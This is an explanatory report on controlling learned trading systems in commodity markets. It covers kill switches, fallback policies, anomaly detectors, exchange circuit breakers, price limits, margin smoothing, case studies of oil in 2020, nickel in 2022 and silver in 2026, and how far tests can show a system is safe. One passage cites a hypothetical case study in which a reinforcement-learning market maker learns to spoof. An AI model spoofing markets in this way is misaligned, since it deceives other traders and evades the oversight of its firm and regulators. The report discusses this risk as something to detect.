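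US policy is still unsettled. Lawmakers have questioned the SEC about the safety of trading agents (Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, 2026). The agenda for a CFTC forum on 28 October included whether and how the agency's rules apply to autonomous agents (EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). On 3 December the CFTC proposed stronger protections for retail traders in commodity derivatives, citing the growth in their numbers (Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections*, 2026). The proposal is open for comment.

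### Stop, sell out or keep hedging

When a system reaches its loss limit, the firm has to decide what to do with the positions it still holds. For example, the firm that sold 100 oil puts with a fixed price of $68 has sold 65 futures as a hedge. Oil has fallen to $66, and the firm's loss limit has just stopped the hedging program.

If the firm does nothing, its hedge stays at 65 futures, although the number it needs changes by about 15 for every $2 move in the oil price. A further $4 move would then cost the firm about $60,000, whether oil dropped to $62 or recovered to $70.

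The firm could close its whole position by buying back the puts and the futures. If frightened sellers ask 50 cents a barrel more than the puts are worth, the firm is certain to pay an extra $50,000. Whoever sells the puts also has to hedge them, so much of the futures selling passes to another firm.

Continuing to hedge may be cheapest if the market stays orderly. But it means selling more futures as the price falls, after the firm has already lost as much as it was prepared to lose. A jump in the price could add a large loss before the program responds.

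One compromise is a reduce-only mode, which permits only trades that lower the firm's risk. This requires measuring the risk of the puts and futures together. A simple limit of 65 futures would block the next hedging sale even though that sale would make the firm safer.

### A spread with one leg left open

Stopping a learned system can be especially dangerous just before a futures contract expires. Suppose the system holds a spread, having bought 100 WTI contracts that expire tomorrow and sold 100 for the following month. If both prices fall by $2, the gain on the contracts it sold cancels the loss on those it bought.

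To close the spread, the system buys back the later contracts, but the price of the expiring ones suddenly drops below the price collar, and the firm's checks reject the sales. Because of the repeated rejections, a supervisor uses the kill switch. Every control has worked as designed, but the firm still holds expiring contracts for 100,000 barrels and no longer has anything to offset them.

Each $2 fall now costs $200,000. If the firm still holds the contracts when trading ends, it must pay about $7 million for oil at $70 a barrel and find storage for it in Cushing. In April 2020, 100 such contracts lost $5.6 million between the settlements of 17 and 20 April. The other leg would have earned back only $460,000, so keeping the spread intact would have helped little. The halt would have done the most harm by preventing the firm from selling while the price was still positive.

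The European Commission's regulation addresses part of this problem. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder and have another way to manage its open orders and positions. In exceptional cases, it may also send an order that its own controls have blocked, if the risk team verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. For this spread, the firm would need someone on duty who understood the position and could reach the exchange without the halted algorithm. The firm could also avoid the problem by requiring the algorithm to close such positions a week before expiry, or by trading both legs as a single order where the exchange allows it.

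### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A loss limit takes effect only after the system has lost money. A firm could act earlier by measuring how much current conditions differ from the training data and handing control to a simpler program when the difference becomes too large.

A common measure takes into account how the inputs usually move together. Let x and y be today's price changes for two neighbouring oil contracts, each divided by its usual daily size, and let c be their correlation in the training data. The score is

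score = (x² − 2cxy + y²) / (1 − c²)

Suppose the usual daily move is $1 and c is 0.95. If both prices fall by $2, the score is 4.1. If one rises by $1 and the other falls by $1, the score is 40, even though each move is ordinary by itself. With normally distributed price changes, about 1% of ordinary days would score above 9.2, so the firm might switch programs at that level. Extreme moves are more common in real prices than in a normal distribution, so this threshold would cause more false alarms.

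The replacement program, called a fallback policy, should be simple enough to test thoroughly. For a market maker, it might cancel the learned system's quotes and sell off the inventory a few contracts at a time. An option seller might return to textbook delta hedging. The fallback takes over whatever positions the learned system has built up, so the firm also has to test it starting from bad positions. The firm also needs a rule for returning control to the learned system, such as a calm hour followed by a person's approval. Without one, the two programs may keep replacing each other and trading back and forth.

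Crises are rare, so even a good detector will give mostly false alarms. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 25 of 2,500 days are crisis days, and that a detector catches 80% of them and gives a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. It will produce 20 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and miss five crisis days. If each false alarm costs $20,000 in lost profit and each correct alarm avoids a $300,000 loss, the firm gives up $1 million in profit to avoid $6 million in losses. But staff who find that five alarms in seven are false may start to ignore them or raise the threshold.

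There is little evidence on how well such detectors work in real trading. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the freeze sometimes halted agents needlessly on quiet days. FMSB advises firms to ask whether their controls would detect a model failure in time, but gives no rates for false alarms or missed failures. ESMA expects firms to record how often each pre-trade control is triggered. Those records would show whether a control is triggered too often, but not which failures it missed.

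Interactive Brokers' software discarded negative oil prices in April 2020, so a detector using the same data might have found nothing unusual. At Knight, the 97 emails identified the fault, but they weren't linked to any control that would stop trading. A detector should therefore check that its data are fresh and complete, and switch programs automatically.

Switching to a fallback can also cause harm if many firms do it at once. FMSB warns that learned market makers with similar strategies could all withdraw together, and similar detectors would have the same effect. The next seller would find more buyers if the fallback kept quoting small quantities at wider spreads than if it cancelled every quote.

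### Can people react in time?

FMSB's practitioners say that human traders supervise their systems and can intervene, and that existing controls already manage many of the risks well. FMSB argues that as models become harder to interpret, firms should focus on monitoring what the models do instead of trying to explain every decision. This is sensible, but FMSB's review supports it with invented case studies, not records of orders that controls stopped or missed.

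In one of those case studies, two dealers use reinforcement learning to make markets in corporate bonds. One program might treat a price move that it caused as news and trade even more, or it might learn to spoof. The gateway limits cannot catch this if every order is within the limits on price and size, so the firm also needs software that looks for suspicious patterns across many orders. FMSB acknowledges that with this much autonomy, it would be difficult to judge whether a firm's controls were adequate.

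Breeden, the Bank of England official, said in a June 2026 speech that having a human approve every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The SEC's example of a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth $6,000, supports her view. EU law allows five seconds for an alert, and in that time the program can send $30 million of orders before anyone has read the alert.

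This is a strong argument against relying on people to stop a system. An automatic limit can stop the orders within a fraction of a second, and a person can then decide whether to restart the system or how to close a spread that expires the next day. The option seller has less time because its hedge may be wrong within minutes, so it needs a fallback that starts without waiting for approval.

Even perfect controls at one firm cover only that firm's orders, so hundreds of accounts can each stay within their limits and still sell the same asset at the same moment. According to Computer Weekly, the Bank of England and other institutions are considering whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash.

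## Circuit breakers, price limits and margin rules at exchanges

An exchange can stop everyone's orders at once, which no trading firm can do. It can also limit how far a price may move in a day, and its clearinghouse decides how much collateral traders must post. Exchanges and regulators developed most of these rules after crashes that did not involve learned trading systems, but the same rules apply to trades made by those systems.

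### What sets off a halt

| Device | Market | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | US shares and their options | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | Halt of at least 15 minutes at 7% and 13%; closure for the day at 20% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | Single US shares | Price stays at the edge of a 5% or 10% band for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
| Dynamic circuit breaker | CME energy and metal futures | Price moves 10% within an hour | Two-minute halt |
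| Velocity logic | CME futures | Price moves too far in an extremely short time | Pause of about 2 to 10 seconds |
| Daily price limit | CME grain and livestock futures | Price reaches a set distance from the previous settlement | Trading may continue, but not beyond the limit |

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains the first device. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. If the index falls 7%, recovers after the halt and falls 7% again, trading continues until it is down 13%. Traders can enter and cancel orders during a halt, and an auction then matches the waiting orders in each share at a single price. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made these rules permanent. The limited hours may matter more if US shares start trading around the clock, the subject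 of an SEC roundtable planned for 17 September (Traders Magazine's *SEC Announces Roundtable on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading* (2026)).

The Limit Up-Limit Down band around a share's recent average price is 5% for larger shares and 10% for others, according to Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls*. A steady fall can fail to trigger this rule, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

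CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives the exchange's thresholds for oil and silver. CME's velocity logic covers price moves over much shorter periods than its dynamic circuit breaker does. Topstep Brokerage's *CME Velocity Logic* describes it as a response to an order book that cannot refill fast enough, and gives the length of the pauses. A similar rule triggered the five-second pause in the Flash Crash of 2010.

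Daily limits cap how far grain and soybean futures prices can move. Twice a year, CME Group averages each crop's futures prices over 45 days and multiplies the result by a percentage, which is 7% for corn. It chose the percentages so that the limits would cover daily price moves 99% of the time on average. CME Group's *Resetting of Price Limits for Grain and Oilseed Futures* (2026) set the limits for May to October 2026 at 30 cents a bushel for corn, 45 cents for wheat and 85 cents for soybeans. A soybean contract covers 5,000 bushels, so its recorded value could change by at most $4,250 in a day under that limit. If certain contracts settle at the limit, the limits widen by about half, to $1.30 for soybeans.

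The price limit for live cattle futures has been 8.5 cents a pound since June, according to CME Group's *Resetting of Price Limits for Live Cattle and Feeder Cattle Futures* (2026). In October CME asked the CFTC to let it reset cattle limits twice a year instead of once, and to lower the percentage used to set the live cattle limit from 3.5% to 3%, according to Western Livestock Journal's *CME Group proposes amendments to cattle futures* (2026).

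### A fast fall and a slow one

The dynamic circuit breaker works out its limits from three numbers, as CME Group explains:

band width = previous settlement price × 10%

lower limit = highest price in the last 60 minutes − band width

upper limit = lowest price in the last 60 minutes + band width

Suppose oil settled at $70 yesterday, so the band is $7 wide, and it trades at $70 until 10 a.m. today. If it falls to $63 by 10:45, it is $7 below the highest price of the past hour, and the exchange halts trading for two minutes. If this happens in the main contract month, trading in the other months halts too.

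Suppose instead that oil falls $5 an hour, from $70 at 10 a.m. to $50 at 2 p.m. The lower limit falls too. At noon, for example, oil trades at $60 and the highest price of the past hour is $65, so the limit is $58. Oil loses 29% in four hours, but trading never halts because the price stays at least $2 above the limit. A trader who bought one contract at $70 has lost $20,000, well over the $12,264 deposit in the earlier example.

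The 60-minute window restarts after each halt. If oil reopens at $63 and keeps falling, the next halt comes at $56. In the last five minutes before the daily settlement, a halt lasts only five seconds, which keeps the exchange from missing the settlement. But leveraged funds often have to trade around that time, so the halts give the least protection during what may be the heaviest forced selling.

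The formula also works only when the price is positive. After oil settled at −$37.63 in April 2020, 10% of the settlement price would have been −$3.76. A band can't have a negative width, so staff would have had to choose a different one.

### Time to find buyers and cash

The main argument for a halt is that buyers may need more time than sellers. A program can sell in milliseconds, while a pension fund may need to hold a meeting before it buys. A halt also gives people time to check whether a headline is true. Brokers can use the time to reach their clients, an argument that *On Commodity Price Limits* (Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst, 2017) traces to the economist Lester Telser.

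Michael Brennan argued that price limits can partly replace margin. If soybeans cannot fall by more than 85 cents in a day, a deposit of $4,250 per contract covers the largest loss that the clearinghouse can record that day. A trader who is short of cash has until the next day to find more. But the limit only postpones the rest of the loss, and the trader may not be able to sell in the meantime.

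A two-minute halt gives market makers enough time to enter new quotes, but not enough for a farmer or an airline to arrange a loan.

Exchanges can also halt only automated orders. When South Korean share index futures rose 5% on 21 October 2026, the exchange paused programmed buy orders for shares for five minutes and left the rest of the market open (EconoTimes' *Korea Exchange Pauses Program Buy Orders as KOSPI 200 Futures Rise 5%* (2026)). Similarly, the freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation let the value traders keep buying while the agents waited, whereas a full halt would have stopped both.

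### The rush to sell before a halt

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their positions, and their selling can cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed how it can arise even among rational investors. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) contains an early version of their model.

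Two investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow, and the more optimistic one borrows to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the share price is roughly an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If the price falls to a set threshold, the market closes for the rest of the period. An optimist who was still in debt then could not sell after further bad news and might be unable to repay. The optimist therefore has to sell shares to repay the debt before the market closes, and the price must drop to what the pessimist will pay.

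Suppose the optimist values the share at $100 and has 90% of the wealth, while the pessimist values it at $90. The price is about $99 while the market is open but $90 when the circuit breaker closes it. If the two were equally wealthy, the price would fall only from $95 to $90. This is why, in the model, a circuit breaker can add more volatility when pessimists have little money.

The optimist starts selling before the price reaches the threshold, so volatility rises as the price approaches it. In the model, a tighter threshold makes extremely large daily price ranges less likely but increases volatility on a typical day. An exchange that chose its threshold from data collected before it had a circuit breaker would underestimate how often trading would stop, and so would a learned trading system trained on the same data.

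The model contains no panic, false news or faulty programs, so it can show the harms of a halt but not most of the benefits. The final version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds tests on real prices. These tests used S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached a circuit breaker, volatility and trading volume increased and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but a market already down 6% has usually had bad news and would probably be volatile without a circuit breaker too.

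In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% limit seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both limits again, and the market closed for the day half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

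The narrow gap between the levels probably made matters worse, because traders still holding shares after the first halt knew that a further 2% fall would lock them in until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of Chinese shares that rose to their own daily limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt.

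The US halt of 27 October 1997 followed a similar course. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 4.54%. Prices fell rapidly when trading resumed, and the market closed early, 24 minutes later. It stabilised the next day, but nobody can tell whether the closure helped.

US regulators then widened the thresholds. The next market-wide halts were in March 2020, when there were four within ten days. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the market approached those halts, and that the market would probably have been fine without them. He recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets and triggers that respond to disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

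South Korea halts share trading for 20 minutes when its main index falls 8%. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year, and Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports another on 15 October. The number of halts may mean that 8% is too tight for such a volatile market, but we can't tell from the count alone how many of these falls would have stopped short of 8% without the rule.

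If selling just before a halt raised a learned trading system's profit in training, the system would learn to do so, even if the theory of the magnet effect had not been built into it. A market full of such systems would reach its halt thresholds more often.

### Do price limits calm commodity markets?

Janardanan and colleagues studied nine farm commodities from 1991 to 2016 and found that prices kept moving in the same direction after a contract closed at its limit. Across 4,456 such closes, the price rose by an average of 0.40% to 0.62% the day after an upward limit and fell by an average of 0.38% to 0.63% the day after a downward one. If speculators had pushed prices too far and the limits had given others time to correct them, prices should have reversed over the next few days.

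The most useful comparison is with days when the price moved at least 90% of the limit without reaching it. The average change after those days was close to zero. Since those moves were almost as large as the moves on limit days, the continuation after limit days probably came from the limit, which had stopped the price from adjusting fully.

*On commodity price limits* (Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst, 2019), the published version of the study, extends the data to more than 5,000 cases in 12 markets. The price changes had not reversed after two weeks. Prices were more likely to hit their limits when stocks of the commodity were low, and speculators did not withdraw afterwards. In October 2003, for example, one live cattle contract rose by its limit on seven trading days in a row after many countries banned Canadian beef because of mad cow disease. The limit did not change the supply of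 beef, so it could only slow the price adjustment.

He and Serra (2022), in *Are price limits cooling off agricultural futures markets?*, studied intraday hog and cattle prices from 2014 to 2019. They found higher volatility and lower liquidity when trading resumed after a limit. This gives little support to the idea that price limits calm markets, although the news that drove the price to the limit may also have kept traders nervous.

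Evidence from wheat is more mixed. Fontinelle and Janzen (2020), in *Ex-ante and Ex-post Effects of Price Limits in Commodity Futures Markets*, compared three US wheat contracts with one in Paris that has no daily limit. Tighter limits had a negligible effect on the chance of a move of 25 cents or more, lowering it by about 0.008 percentage points from 1.11%. They raised the chance that such a move would end at the limit by 0.066 percentage points from 0.05%. Fontinelle and Janzen interpret the second result as a magnet effect, but prices would hit a tighter limit more often even if nobody traded differently.

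None of these studies tests the argument about margin. A limit that delays a price change by a day could still prevent a default if the losing trader uses that day to find cash.

### When only one market stops

Grain futures have daily price limits, but the options on them do not. Suppose soybeans settled at $11.00, and news of a huge harvest makes them worth $9.50. With a limit of 85 cents, the futures price stops at $10.15, where many traders want to sell and almost nobody wants to buy.

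Traders can still work out a lower price from options. Buying a put and selling a call with the same fixed price has the same payoff as selling a futures contract, so, ignoring interest,

implied futures price = fixed price + call price − put price

If options with a strike price of $10.00 cost 10 cents for the call and 60 cents for the put, the implied futures price is $9.50. A dealer who needs to sell futures as a hedge can use the options to sell at this price instead, if someone will trade with them.

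He and Serra found that the volume of options trading dropped while futures were at their price limits, and that the futures price implied by options was biased and very noisy. Janardanan and colleagues found that this implied price still helped to predict the futures price at the next opening. Both findings can be true, because an estimate may be informative on average over many days but a poor guide on any one of them.

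A learned trading system that uses only futures prices would receive misleading data. The price barely moves from $10.15, so measured volatility drops towards zero and a risk model might allow a larger position. The clearinghouse also records a loss of 85 cents when the true loss is about $1.50. Expiring options are affected too, because automatic exercise depends on the official price. If the future settles at $10.15, CME would not automatically exercise a $10.00 put, even though the soybeans are worth $9.50. The holder would have to give instructions to exercise it.

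Price limits also don't apply to grain contracts that are about to expire. If a trader has bought the expiring month and sold the next one, the first can keep falling after the second has reached its limit. The trader then keeps losing money on the first without gaining any more on the second.

Exchanges coordinate halts better in other markets. A market-wide halt in US shares also stops options on those shares, and CME pauses oil or silver options when velocity logic stops the underlying futures. But CME cannot stop the WTI contract on its rival ICE or a private swap between a bank and an airline.

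The UBS SDIC Silver Futures Fund is a Chinese fund that holds silver futures, and its shares trade on the Shenzhen exchange. In late January 2026, buyers had pushed the shares 36% to 64% above the price of Shanghai silver futures, according to Market Index's *Gold and silver suffer historic crash, wiping $7 trillion* (2026). The fund's official notice, which Lanci quotes in *Silver*, announced that trading in the shares would halt for all of 30 January. It was the fund's second halt since 22 January, and four oil funds had shorter halts that day (FX Leaders' *Silver Fund Full-Day Halt, Oil Funds Paused*).

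Trading in the Chinese fund was halted because its share price was inflated, but the halt came on the day silver crashed. The largest US silver fund fell 28.54% that day, according to Longport, while the Chinese fund's investors could not sell.

The following Monday, the managers began valuing the fund's silver at global prices instead of Shanghai prices. The value of its assets dropped by a record 31.5%, and some investors protested, Bloomberg reported in *China Silver Fund Revaluation Sparks 31% Drop, Pushback* (Swissinfo). The fund's shares could fall by at most 10% a day. On Friday 6 February, they fell by the full 10% again after a one-hour halt, Reuters reported in *China's silver fund plummets again after trading halt* (The Financial Express, 2026).

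By then the shares had fallen more than 40% from their January peak but still cost 3.099 yuan, 29% more than the 2.4073 yuan of assets behind each one (The Standard's *China's slumping silver futures fund suspends trading to protect investors*). If silver's price had stayed the same, the shares would have had to fall for three more days to close the gap. The limit gave investors a week to think, but anyone who bought during that week paid more than the assets behind the shares were worth.

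Market Index also claims that investors trapped in the fund sold US silver funds and futures instead, and that this added to the global crash. It cites no trading records, and small investors in China would have needed foreign accounts to do this. The effect is possible, but its size is unknown.

### Nickel, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had the power to stop trading in March 2022, but it could not see most of the position that threatened the market. Tsingshan, a Chinese company and the world's largest nickel producer, had bet that the price would fall. Bloomberg reported that the company's short position exceeded 150,000 tonnes, of which only about a fifth was held directly on the LME. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which hedged by selling nickel on the exchange. The LME therefore saw short positions at several banks instead of one very large position at one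 company.

Tsingshan also produced nickel, but mostly in forms that were not pure enough to deliver on the LME, so it could not simply hand over its own metal to close the position.

Russia is a major nickel supplier, and its invasion of Ukraine in February raised fears of a shortage. On Monday 7 March the price rose by 66%, from about $28,900 a tonne to about $48,000. A short position of 150,000 tonnes would have lost nearly $2.9 billion that day. Banks demanded more margin, and traders who had sold nickel short had to buy it back, which pushed the price up further. Early on 8 March the price passed $100,000 a tonne.

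The LME had no daily price limit at the time. It did have price bands, which reject orders too far from recent prices. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later found that the fairly junior staff on duty overnight had widened the bands and then suspended them. Removing the bands let the price rise faster.

The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m., when the price was around $80,000. It then cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. Its clearinghouse had calculated that keeping the trades would require $19.75 billion in margin, and the LME feared that several of its members would default. Cancelling the trades returned the price to Monday's close. This helped those who had sold nickel earlier and took profits from those who had sold it that morning at high prices.

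The cancellation also broke hedges. A trading program that had sold nickel on the LME that morning and bought shares in a nickel producer as a hedge would have had the nickel sale cancelled but still owned the shares. It would not have learned to expect this from price history.

Tsingshan's banks agreed not to close its positions while it arranged more credit. The nickel market reopened on 16 March with a daily price limit of 5%, which the LME widened in steps to 15%. The price fell by the limit on each of the first four days, so sellers found hardly any buyers for most of that time. Producers and steelmakers whose contracts used the LME price went without a reliable one for about two weeks.

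The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued the LME for about $456 million and $15 million respectively. They argued that the exchange had no power to cancel the trades and had acted unfairly. The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023. It accepted that the LME's rules allowed the cancellation in a disorderly market and that the exchange did not have to consult the traders first. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The courts did not decide whether better controls could have made the cancellation unnecessary. In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls.

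The LME has kept daily price limits. With a 15% limit, Tsingshan's loss on 150,000 tonnes on Monday would have been about $650 million instead of $2.9 billion, and the price would have taken at least eight days to reach $80,000. Tsingshan would have had more time to borrow, though traders with short positions would have struggled to close them.

Since 2022 the LME has also required weekly reports of off-exchange positions. Nickel's price tripled within a week, but Tsingshan had built up its position over months, so weekly reports should have revealed it. FCA rules published in 2025, which start in July 2026, give UK exchanges more responsibility for limiting positions and for collecting information on related private contracts.

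### Margin that rises less in a crisis

Clearinghouses collect both initial margin and variation margin. Traders have to pay variation margin in full to cover losses that have already happened. Initial margin depends largely on recent volatility, so it tends to rise when traders are already short of cash.

European Union rules, which the UK kept after leaving, require clearinghouses to soften this effect in one of three ways:

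- collect 25% more than the calculated margin in calm times, and let traders use up this buffer in a crisis
- give at least 25% of the weight in the calculation to data from stressed periods
- never charge less than the margin implied by ten years of volatility

The table applies these methods to a contract whose calculated margin rises from $10,000 to $20,000. The assumed margin is $30,000 when based only on stressed periods and $14,000 when based on ten years of volatility.

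| Method | Calm market | Crisis | Extra cash due |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% buffer | $12,500 | $20,000 | $7,500 |
| 25% weight on stressed periods | $15,000 | $22,500 | $7,500 |
| Ten-year floor | $14,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |

These methods cost traders money in calm years. An airline with 1,000 such contracts would have to post between $2.5 million and $5 million more margin than without them, which costs $125,000 to $250,000 a year at an interest rate of 5%. Some firms may therefore hedge less or move to private contracts, which are harder for exchanges to see.

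The silver crash of 2026 shows how much such rules could achieve. CME raised its margin rate for silver from 9% to 18% between 28 January and 6 February. It also raised the rate for gold from 6% to 8% on 2 February, as Market Index reports. If CME had already required 15% for silver throughout January, the margin on one contract would have been $86,250 instead of $63,250 with silver at $115 an ounce, so a trader with a fixed amount of cash could have bought 27% fewer contracts. The later increase to 15% would then have caused no margin calls.

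But a higher rate in January would not have reduced the $150,000 of variation margin due on each contract as silver fell from $115 to $85. Smoother initial margin helps mainly by limiting how much traders can buy with borrowed money before the crash.

Since CME switched to percentages in January, the deposit rises and falls with the price. At a rate of 11%, the same fall in price lowers the deposit from $63,250 to $46,750, which gives a buyer some relief. In a squeeze like nickel's, the deposit rises, and traders who have sold must find more cash for it on top of their losses.

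The Iran war was a harder test. Initial margin for jet fuel rose by 566%, some firms that had sold jet fuel faced losses of up to $100 million, and Asian banks closed out some of their energy clients. If a 566% rise takes the calculated margin from $1 million to $6.66 million, a 25% buffer reduces the extra cash due only from $5.66 million to $5.41 million. Most clearinghouses came through the disruption, but this doesn't show that the smoothing rules worked, because clearinghouses protect themselves by collecting more margin from clients, who have to find the cash.

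In January 2025, three international groups of regulators proposed that clearinghouses give traders tools to calculate how margin would change in different scenarios. A firm could use such a tool to decide how much cash a learned trading system needs in reserve, but the reserve could be too small if conditions became worse than in any scenario the firm had tested.

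## What tests and supervision can show before a crisis

A firm can use a margin calculator to work out how much cash it would need if silver fell by 30%, but not to predict what a learned trading system would do during the fall. The firm can only find that out before a real crash by running the system through past or invented crashes, or by letting it trade small amounts in the live market.

### Four kinds of test

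A backtest replays recorded prices and calculates what the system would have earned. Because the data are real, it can expose practical faults. Replaying 20 April 2020 would show whether the software can handle a negative oil price. But recorded prices don't react to the system's orders. Suppose the system sells 60 oil contracts and the backtest assumes that all of them fetch the best bid of $69.99. This overstates the proceeds by $700 in the normal order book described earlier and by almost $25,000 in the nervous one. A more careful backtest can count the waiting orders, but no record shows whether other traders would have withdrawn their bids or joined the selling.

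An agent-based simulator replaces recorded prices with programs that trade with one another, so the simulated market reacts to the trades of the system being tested. However, the designers choose the rules for those reactions, and several sets of rules can fit the same history. For example, two simulators could both reproduce the 30% drop in the silver crash of January 2026, even if forced selling caused half of the fall in one and only a quarter in the other.

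In a stress scenario, testers choose what goes wrong and calculate the consequences. Suppose the system has bought 500 oil contracts and the firm has $6 million in spare cash. If oil falls by $10, the firm must pay $5 million to cover the loss. If the initial margin rises from $12,264 to $18,000 a contract, it must deposit another $2.9 million. The firm can afford either payment but not both, and the two changes tend to happen together. A simple scenario also sets the price path in advance, so it leaves out any effect of the system's own selling on prices.

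A limited live trial gives the system a small sum of real money. The firm can check the data feeds, the delays and how often real traders fill the system's quotes. But an order for one contract hardly moves the price, so the trial shows little about how an order for a thousand would affect it. A trial may also end before anything unusual happens. If a market has one or two crises in a decade, a three-month trial has at most a 5% chance of including one.

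| Test | Does the market react to the system? | Can it represent physical supply, futures, options and margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | No | Only as they were, and only where records exist |
| Agent-based simulator | Yes, by assumed rules | Yes, if the designers model each of them |
| Stress scenario | Only as far as the testers specify | Yes, as assumed changes in stocks, prices and margin rates |
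| Limited live trial | Yes, but small orders have little effect | Yes, but only in current conditions |

### Putting a commodity market into a simulator

For commodities, the simulator has an advantage over the other tests because its parts can act on one another repeatedly. One for oil might go through these steps every simulated minute:

1. Update the amount of oil arriving, the amount refineries use and the space left in the tanks.
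2. Let arbitrageurs with free tank space buy oil for early delivery and sell it forward. Once the tanks are full, they stop.
3. Let option dealers adjust their hedges to the latest futures price.
4. Collect losses and any extra initial margin from traders, and sell the positions of those who can't pay.
5. Let the learned trading system place its orders, calculate the new price and start again.

Leaving out some of these steps can hide most of the danger. Suppose that selling 1,000 contracts lowers the oil price by 10 cents. Each $1 fall makes option dealers sell 4,000 contracts, and margin calls force other traders to sell 2,000 more. By the amplification formula for option dealers, the dealers alone turn an initial $1 fall into $1.67, and margin calls alone turn it into $1.25. Together they turn it into $2.50, more than the $1.92 you would get by adding their separate effects.

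Adding a learned system that sells 1,000 contracts for each $1 fall deepens the fall by 11 cents in a simulator without dealers or margin calls, but by 83 cents, to $3.33, in the combined market. The firm could therefore approve the system after a test that missed nearly 90% of its effect.

The designers would still have to guess who has reserved tank space, what private swaps the banks hold and how close other traders are to their margin limits. They can run the test over a range of guesses and see which ones change the result.

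### How many crises would be enough?

Suppose a firm counts a crisis as a failure if the system exceeds its loss limit, and the system has come through ten crises without one. If it fails in a share p of all crises, and the crises are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Crises passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
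|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The system's true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but ten passes can't rule out a rate of 26%. At that rate, a system that faces two crises in a decade has a 45% chance of failing at least once. One failure in the ten would raise the bound to 39%. At one or two crises per decade, collecting 299 from one market would take 1,500 to 3,000 years.

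The bound rises if the crises aren't independent. If five of the ten were sudden gluts and five were sudden shortages, and the system always reacts the same way to the same kind of crisis, its ten passes amount to two independent results and the bound is 78%. Counting several markets separately doesn't help much, because one event can affect them all, as the pandemic did with crude oil, diesel and jet fuel in spring 2020.

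Crises also differ from one another. The price of the nearest oil contract collapsed in 2020 because storage tanks were full, but soared in 2026 because the Strait of Hormuz was closed. Traders who had sold nickel short had to buy, while a leveraged fund had to sell silver. Exchanges also change their rules after a crisis, as the London Metal Exchange did when it introduced daily price limits, so even an identical shock would occur under different rules the next time.

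Some firms measure risk using data that leaves out past crises. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, based its risk calculations on data that did not go back to the high volatility of 1987, according to *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system.

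The system also changes. Strictly speaking, a newly retrained model has no record in a crisis, so a firm that retrains every month will rarely have a version that has traded through one. The firm can test each new version on past crises instead of waiting for another, but the model may have been trained on those same crises.

Choosing the best of many versions adds a further bias. A version that fails in one crisis in five has an 11% chance of passing all ten. If a firm tries 20 such versions, and each passes or fails independently of the others, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes all ten. The firm will pick that one, even though it is no better than the rest.

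The points above concern the loss limit. Even a real crisis doesn't clearly show whether a system deepened a market fall, because nobody can observe what the price would have done without the system.

### What simulated crises can add

A computer may be able to run 299 invented crises overnight. If the system passes them all, the bound of just under 1% applies to crises drawn from that simulator. Suppose 90% of real crises resemble the simulated ones, and the firm knows nothing about how the system would behave in the rest. The upper bound for real crises is then

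0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

A million more simulated passes would lower this only to 10%. The 90% is a guess, and crises that have never happened are the hardest to include.

Failures in the simulator are more useful than passes. If the system loses too much when storage tanks fill and margin requirements double on the same day, its designers can repeat that day, changing one condition at a time, to find the cause. They can also run the same day without the system to see what difference it made, which they can't do in a real market.

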